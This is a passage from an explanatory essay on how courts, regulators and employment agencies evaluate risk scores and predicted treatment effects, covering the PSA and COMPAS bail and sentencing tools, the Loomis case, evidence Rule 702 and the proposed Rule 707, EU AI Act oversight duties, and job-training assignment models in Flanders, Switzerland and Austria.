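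*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the same trial to look for better scoring rules that people can still understand. Overlap fails completely because the PSA always gives the same recommendation to defendants with the same inputs, so any estimate of what a different recommendation would do has to extrapolate beyond the data.

### When judges overrule a score

Imai and colleagues also ran a trial of the PSA covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges there were much harsher than the score, while the judge in Dane County was more lenient.

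| Share of all cases | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail against a recommendation to release | 9% | 7% | 53% | 46% |
| Release against a recommendation not to | 21% | 17% | 5% | 6% |
| Any departure | 30% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

In both places, seeing the score raised agreement with it by only about six percentage points, though the Utah judges released more people, 24% instead of 18%.

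Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so what judges know beyond the recorded data can be valuable.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a strong case for following predictions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on New York City arrests and estimated that using predicted risk to decide which defendants to jail could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

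Researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they compared strict and lenient judges who see similar defendants. They started with the people lenient judges had released, because they knew whether those people had missed court. They then treated the defendants the model rated riskiest as jailed, until the proportion in jail matched that of a stricter judge, and counted the missed court dates among the rest. This works because jail prevents missed court dates by definition. The same calculation couldn't show what supervision would achieve, because some people miss court under supervision and the model doesn't predict which ones.

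In the Utah records, it is easy to mistake a difference in risk between defendants for an effect of cash bail. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing, in cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without bail. A more likely reason for this 4.2-point difference than bail itself is that judges demanded cash from defendants who worried them, much as doctors gave the hypothetical drug to the most severe cases.

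Ignorability is more plausible in Utah than in most courts. Judges at this stage decided from written files without a hearing, so they couldn't react to a defendant's manner. Imai and colleagues obtained the same files, including the officers' accounts of the arrests, which they adjusted for with the help of a language model. A judge who remembered a defendant from an earlier case would still know something the researchers didn't. "Cash bail" also covers both people who pay and go home and people who can't pay and stay in jail, and it could affect these two groups very differently.

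### What may a defendant examine?

The leading American case on secret risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge referred to his high-risk rating from COMPAS, the proprietary score that Rudin compared with a rule of a few lines. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the developer kept its weights secret.

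The court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings stating, among other things, that the weights are secret, that the score is based on group data, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

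Checking inputs can reveal a wrong date of birth but not a badly chosen weight in the model. A judge warned that a score lacks local validation still can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

In Loomis's case, the court allowed judges to consider the risk score when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and on what conditions. Those decisions depend partly on how the supervision and conditions would affect the offender. A high score means that people with similar answers often reoffended, but it doesn't show whether drug treatment or a curfew would have stopped them. Even the full formula would not have given Loomis evidence about that.

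### The reliability test for expert evidence

In American federal trials, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering the testimony must show the judge that, more likely than not, it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The test draws on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. Federal judges therefore have long experience assessing evidence about effects, including whether a study dealt with confounding.

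An expert who relies on an AI system has to meet this test, but the rules are less clear when no expert testifies. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who tells the jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no rule directly prevents.

A proposed Rule 707 would have closed the gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence. Some critics thought it too broad. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, one lawyers' association feared that it would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts they would need.

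In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to advance the rule and reported a new draft for further study. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. Under the draft note, judges should reject the output in most cases if nobody can explain the system. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system learned and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system makes few errors.

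The committee's position is close to Durán and Jongsma's view that demonstrated reliability can replace understanding, and it has the same weakness when a model predicts an effect. Like the FDA's guidance on clinical software, the draft note doesn't separate tests of predicted outcomes from tests of predicted effects. It does advise judges to ask whether the training data represent the people in the case and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. An independent evaluator could look for confounding.

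The rule has made little progress since. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at the committee's meeting in October struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the results of ordinary software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported in November that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

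Rule 707 would have changed little for pretrial scores, because the Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to bail or sentencing. A model therefore faces a stricter test when someone offers it as evidence in a lawsuit over money than when a judge uses it to decide whether to jail someone.

#### A legal question that the CATE cannot answer

Even good evidence about a treatment's effects may not settle a court case. Suppose a severely ill patient died after his doctor failed to prescribe the hypothetical drug. A randomized trial has shown that 40% of such patients die without the drug and 30% die with it. In an ordinary negligence case, his family has to prove that he would more likely than not have survived with the drug.

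Of every 100 patients, 40 would die without the drug. If the drug never kills anyone, it saves 10 of those 40, so the chance that it would have saved this patient is 25%, and the family loses. If the drug also kills some patients who would otherwise live, it must save more than 10 to produce the same death rates, so the chance is higher than 25% and could be as high as 100%. The trial can't show whether the drug kills such patients. An expert could therefore meet every requirement of Rule 702 with a perfect estimate of the CATE and still be unable to say whether this patient would have lived.

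### Oversight and explanation in Europe

The European Union's AI Act classifies certain systems for courts and police as high-risk, including some that assess the risk of reoffending and some that help judges apply the law to facts. It bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias and overrule the system. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027.

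The duty of oversight assumes that a competent person can notice when the output is wrong, which is doubtful when the output is a predicted effect. In the experiments with a made-up disease, the physicians could overrule the wrong labels but came to believe them.

European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU clarified this right in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. A company that claims the explanation would reveal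 trade secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's right to it against the company's interest in secrecy. In Loomis there was no such procedure for the weights in COMPAS.

If the company tells a customer that she would have passed the check with 500 euros more income a month, that doesn't show that the extra income would make her more likely to pay her bills. The ruling also doesn't directly help a defendant challenge a bail decision, because a separate directive covers data that police and criminal courts process.

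### Does any of these rules require evidence about effects?

None of these rules requires a court to show that supervision, bail or detention would improve a defendant's behaviour before a judge relies on a score. The AI Act requires a level of accuracy appropriate to a system's intended purpose, so a developer whose stated purpose is to predict missed court dates can comply without any evidence about the effects of reminders or supervision. Overseers must understand a system's limits, so the duty of oversight might still help if the instructions stated plainly that the score doesn't predict what any condition would change.

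Rule 702 comes closest to a check on predicted treatment effects, because it lets the other side challenge an expert's evidence that a drug or chemical caused an injury. Bail hearings have no equivalent. A judge who orders supervision rarely has to state how much it will help, so the defence usually has no figure to dispute.

Courts could measure the effect of supervision themselves. A county with too few places for supervision could assign them by lottery among defendants whom the judge is willing to release with or without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed court dates from 30% to 20%, the county would need about 290 people in each group. Finding out whom supervision helps most would take longer. If the effect were 10 percentage points larger in one half of the defendants than in the other, the county would need about four times as many people to have the same chance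 of detecting the difference.

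## How are predicted effects checked in economic policy?

An employment agency with limited training places has to decide which job-seekers to send. An effect model could predict how much a course would increase the time each person spends in work. In *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019) built such a model for Flanders, in northern Belgium, using records from the region's public employment service, where Bollens works.

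The data cover about 60,000 people aged 21 to 55 who lost a job and began claiming benefits between December 2014 and June 2016. About 3,640 of them started one of three programmes within nine months. The researchers adjusted for 54 recorded characteristics, including language skills and past employment, and followed people for 30 months after a programme began. Without a programme, the average person would have worked for 16 of those months.

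| Programme | Participants | Average effect, in months of work | Range across eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short vocational training (under 6 months) | 1,305 | +3.4 | +1.2 to +8.0 |
| Long vocational training (6 to 10 months) | 1,220 | +1.0 | −1.7 to +4.9 |
| Orientation training (choosing a profession) | 1,115 | −1.4 | −2.8 to +2.5 |

The negative effects arise mostly because people look for work less while they are on a course, which economists call the lock-in effect. Orientation training lasts only about a month, but 45% of its participants entered another programme within three months of finishing.

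The last column comes from sorting people into groups with similar predicted effects. Recent migrants who spoke little Dutch gained most, and Belgian-born people with fluent Dutch and steady work histories gained least. Estimates for individuals were much less certain. The model predicted that short training would help 99% of people, but only about 34% of these predictions differed significantly from zero.

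Cockx and colleagues then simulated other ways of filling the existing places. In the best version, people whose assignment changed would spend about 19% more time in work and 8% less time unemployed. Across all job-seekers, average time in work would rise only from 16.1 to 16.4 months, because just 6% get a place.

These figures are the model's own estimates of what its recommendations would achieve. A rule that picks the programme with the highest predicted outcome for each person also tends to pick predictions that are too high by chance, so the real gain is probably smaller. With unlimited places, the model would assign 97% of people to short training, raising the predicted average to 19.4 months. That figure is even less reliable because the researchers assume that one person's training doesn't affect another's job prospects. They consider this plausible because the programmes are small,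 which would no longer be true if nearly everyone took short training.

### What the Flemish checks could find

The employment service had no randomized trial, so the estimates depend on ignorability. As a negative control, the researchers used people's employment during an earlier period of unemployment, which later training could not have affected.

The estimated effects on the first nine months of the earlier period were close to zero for short training and orientation. For long training the estimate was half a month, with a standard error of 0.3, which is compatible with no bias but also with a bias of a month. The researchers dropped a fourth programme, intensive counselling, because it failed the test. They also dropped Dutch lessons because of poor overlap, since almost everyone who took them was a foreigner with limited Dutch.

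The test covers only people who had registered as unemployed in Flanders between 2008 and early 2014. It therefore leaves out migrants who arrived later, even though recent migrants have the largest predicted effects. A caseworker might wonder, for example, whether migrants who sign up for a course are more likely to be planning to stay in Belgium. If so, and if people who leave the country count as out of work, training would look more effective in the records than it is.

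Caseworkers could also examine a readable version of the recommendations. The researchers fitted policy trees, and one with three levels achieved about 70% of the best black-box rule's gain:

- People aged 28 or under get no programme.
- Older people from eastern EU countries get short training if they worked in Belgium for less than about ten months in the last two years, and long training otherwise.
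- Other people over 28 get orientation training if they speak no Dutch, and no programme if they speak some.

Anyone who reads this tree can see that it treats people differently by country of birth. Cockx and colleagues acknowledge that this may be legally or politically unacceptable, and suggest refitting the tree without any characteristics it may not use.

A tree with four levels did slightly better but contained a stranger rule. It assigned certain migrants over 34 to long training if they had become unemployed in December 2014, the first month in the data, and assigned no programme to similar people who lost their jobs later. No future job-seeker can meet that condition, and a caseworker would have no reason to think the month mattered. The split probably reflects chance or a quirk in the records, and it would have been very hard to find in a forest of a thousand trees.

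### Can caseworkers judge effects?

Spotting an absurd date is easier than judging whether a course would help a particular person. If caseworkers could do the second, the people they sent to a programme should gain more from it than the average job-seeker would:

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | T = 1] > E[Y₁ − Y₀]

Cockx and colleagues found no sign that people in Flanders were sent to the programmes that helped them most. Of 30 tests for differences between the groups sent to different programmes, only one found a clear difference, and participants in that case gained less than average. Assigning the same number of places at random would have produced the same average time in work, 16.1 months.

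In *What is the value added by caseworkers?*, Lechner and Smith (2007) compared the choices that Swiss caseworkers made in 1998 with other ways of assigning unemployed people to programmes. The caseworkers' choices led to roughly the same employment rate as random assignment, and a statistical rule would have done considerably better. Lechner and Smith point out that caseworkers may have given the most expensive help to the worst-off clients rather than trying to maximize employment, or that local and federal authorities may have limited their choices.

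The Flemish employment service also judged caseworkers by targets such as having 70% of trainees in work within six months of a course, which gave them a reason to train people who were likely to find work rather than those whom training would help most. Suppose one job-seeker has an 80% chance of finding work without training and an 82% chance with it, while another's chance would rise from 20% to 45%. Training the second achieves far more, but training the first is more likely to meet the target. Caseworkers who learn from such targets get better at predicting who will find work, which may not help them predict the effect of training.

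Both studies have a weakness that favours the statistical rule. They estimate effects from recorded characteristics and assume that caseworkers know nothing else that matters. If two clients have identical records, but a caseworker notices that one is eager to become a welder and sends him on the welding course, he may gain more than the other client would have. The model predicts the same effect for both, so the comparison misses the benefit of her choice. The results therefore show that caseworkers made poor use of the recorded information, but they may still have made good use of other things they knew about their clients.

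Bell and Orr (2002), in *Screening (and creaming?) applicants to job training programs*, studied American projects that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Staff rated the applicants before a lottery decided who would be trained, so the researchers could measure the effect of training separately for people with high and low ratings. Staff could base their ratings on anything they had noticed in an interview, but the ratings were a poor guide to who would gain most from training. The "creaming" in the title means choosing the applicants who would do best even without training, which can make a programme look successful without making it more useful.

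This evidence weakens the case for asking caseworkers whether a predicted effect looks right, but they can still find faults in the records. For example, work histories in the Flemish data begin only when a person first registers as unemployed. Someone who first loses a job after 15 years of steady work, or a migrant who has only worked abroad, therefore appears to have no work experience. A caseworker could warn an analyst about this gap even if they couldn't predict how much anyone would gain.

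### What happened when caseworkers got predictions

Swiss employment offices tested whether predictions would improve caseworkers' choices. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, by Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, describes a system that predicted each unemployed person's outcome under every available programme and suggested the best one. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices were randomly assigned to use the system, and they kept full discretion over the choice of programme.

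Lechner and his co-authors report that caseworkers largely ignored a system that suggested programmes for job-seekers based on predicted effects. They conclude that caseworkers need stronger incentives to follow such systems. Stronger incentives would make sense if the predictions were right, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were, because the system changed which programme people received in so few cases. An agency that forces its staff to follow an untested model may replace their errors with the model's. It could instead reward caseworkers in a randomly chosen half of its offices for following the suggestions, then compare how many job-seekers find work in each half. This would test the predictions and the incentives together.

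Cockx and colleagues expect caseworkers to be more willing to follow a short decision tree than a black box because they could understand it, but their study did not test this with caseworkers. The Swiss experiment doesn't settle the question either, since staff with full discretion could ignore a readable rule as easily as an opaque one.

### Targeting by risk and by effect

If staff can't tell who will benefit, an agency may follow a simpler rule and help those who are most likely to do badly without help. The experiment with reminders to New York college students shows how much benefit an agency can lose this way. Athey and colleagues used the 2017 data to estimate how many students would have applied for financial aid by the deadline if the colleges had reminded only half of them. With no reminders, 36.5% would have applied.

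| Which half gets reminders | Share who apply in time | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply | about 38.5% | less than a third |
| A random half | about 40% | half |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a simpler model | about 42% | about 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked worse than choosing students at random. Reminding those most likely to apply anyway did quite well, and even beat the causal forest when more than half of the students could get reminders. Both policies would have seemed reasonable beforehand, since a weak reminder might help the students furthest from applying or only those already close to applying. An experiment was needed to find out which was true.

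The simpler model in the last row first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder multiplies everybody's odds of applying by the same number:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(x) + βt

Here p is the probability of applying, α(x) depends on the student's characteristics, and t is 1 with a reminder and 0 without. If the reminder multiplies the odds of applying by 1.3, a student with a 5% chance gains 1.4 percentage points, one with a 50% chance gains 6.5, and one with a 90% chance gains 2.1. The model therefore ranks students with middling chances first.

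This simpler model worked better here than a causal forest of 3,000 trees, and a college administrator could understand it much more easily. The forest had to estimate every difference in effect from noisy comparisons, while the simpler model had to estimate only one number, β, after predicting the students' chances. The simpler model would do badly if effects followed another pattern. When Athey and colleagues simulated data with much larger differences between students, the forest did best.

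They also applied the slope test to the forest's predictions. The slope was between 0.55 and 0.79 across both years, so the predicted differences between students were real but exaggerated.

Students who had dropped out by the time the messages went out gained less from them. This was one of the clearest differences, and staff could easily have explained it. Once the college knew who was still enrolled, splitting students by enrollment separated large effects from small ones about as well as splitting them by the forest's predictions.

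In Flanders, people with worse job prospects gained more from training, which is almost the reverse of the pattern for the New York reminders. Those who gained most would have worked for about 13 of the 30 months without training, compared with 19 months for those who gained least. People with poor prospects lose little by spending a few months on a course, because they probably wouldn't have found a job in that time anyway. An agency that used the New York pattern to choose trainees would have trained the wrong people, although the Flemish result doesn't come from an experiment.

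IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* describes a study of cash transfers in Kenya in which giving money to the households that would benefit most led to significantly better outcomes than giving it based on poverty alone.

### Who needs to understand the model?

The Australian education study argues that transparency in policy serves two purposes, usability and accountability, and that a tool that is good for one may be poor for the other. Usability is transparency for analysts and decision-makers, which helps them learn how a policy works and find faults such as a variable measured after treatment. Accountability is transparency for the people subject to the policy, who may want to know why the government made a decision and whom to hold responsible if it was wrong.

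They also point out that effect models usually inform a policy process instead of deciding individual cases. They imagine a vaccination campaign that publishes leaflets in several languages and helps everyone except Vietnamese speakers. An official who learned this from an effect model would check the Vietnamese translation rather than stop sending the leaflets. Similarly, the Flemish finding that training helps migrants with little Dutch could lead the employment service to create more training places for them, without any formula deciding who gets one.

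This use changes what accountability requires. A list of Shapley values can show why a model predicted a small effect for Vietnamese speakers, but it can't show what the official concluded from it or what else she considered. The researchers also argue that if she relied only on a simple summary of a causal forest, the public needs to understand only the summary, because the forest influenced her only through it. Their argument holds for explaining why she acted, but to find out whether she was misled, somebody also has to check that the summary matches the forest and that the forest's estimates are right.

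Predicting effects instead of risk also changes what counts as unfair. Critics often object when a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity affects a risk model's score. But leaving such a characteristic out of an effect model could hide that a service fails a minority, so nobody would fix the problem.

When a model is easy to use, an official may read too much into details that would have changed with another sample. IZA World of Labor describes a study that divided housing data into ten random parts and used the same method to predict prices in each. The predictions agreed closely, but only some of the models used the number of rooms.

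Governments have little experience with models that predict treatment effects. In 2024 the Australian researchers knew of only one government that had used such a model, the Australian Capital Territory, whose education department worked with academics to estimate how students' wellbeing affected their later results. The examples in IZA World of Labor's overview also come from academic research. According to Cockx and colleagues, the Flemish employment service was very willing to use these methods in future evaluations and assignments.

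### The Austrian job-seeker score

Employment agencies have far more experience with risk models. The most disputed was the one that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced in 2018. It sorted job-seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. The high group had more than a 66% chance of working for at least 90 days in the next seven months. The low group had less than a 25% chance of working for at least 180 days in the next two years, and everyone else was in the middle group.

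The AMS planned to concentrate expensive help, such as training, on the middle group and to offer the low group cheaper support. Caseworkers would see each job-seeker's score during their meetings and could move the person to a different group.

The score predicted outcomes rather than the effect of training, so the plan relied on an assumption that the model did not test: that people with middling chances gain most from training. In New York, people with middling chances did gain most from reminders. But if Austrian job-seekers resembled those in Flanders, the AMS would have withheld training from many of the people who would have gained most from it.

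People objected to the AMS's model largely because they could read it. A published version listed the weight of each characteristic. Being a woman, being over 50 or having a health impairment lowered the score, and having to care for relatives lowered it for women but not for men. The AMS replied that the weights described existing disadvantages in the labour market. Publishing them made the agency more accountable, since critics could dispute specific numbers.

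But the weights could not show whether the system would harm women. A lower score could move a woman from the high group to the middle one, where she would get more help, or from the middle group to the low one, where she would get less. Whether either change was good for her depended on how much the help would improve her chances, which none of the model's weights measured.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority ordered the AMS to stop using the system from 2021, when a national launch was due. A court lifted the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back, because the lower court had not properly established how far the score would determine caseworkers' decisions. The caseworkers' formal power to overrule the score did not settle that question.
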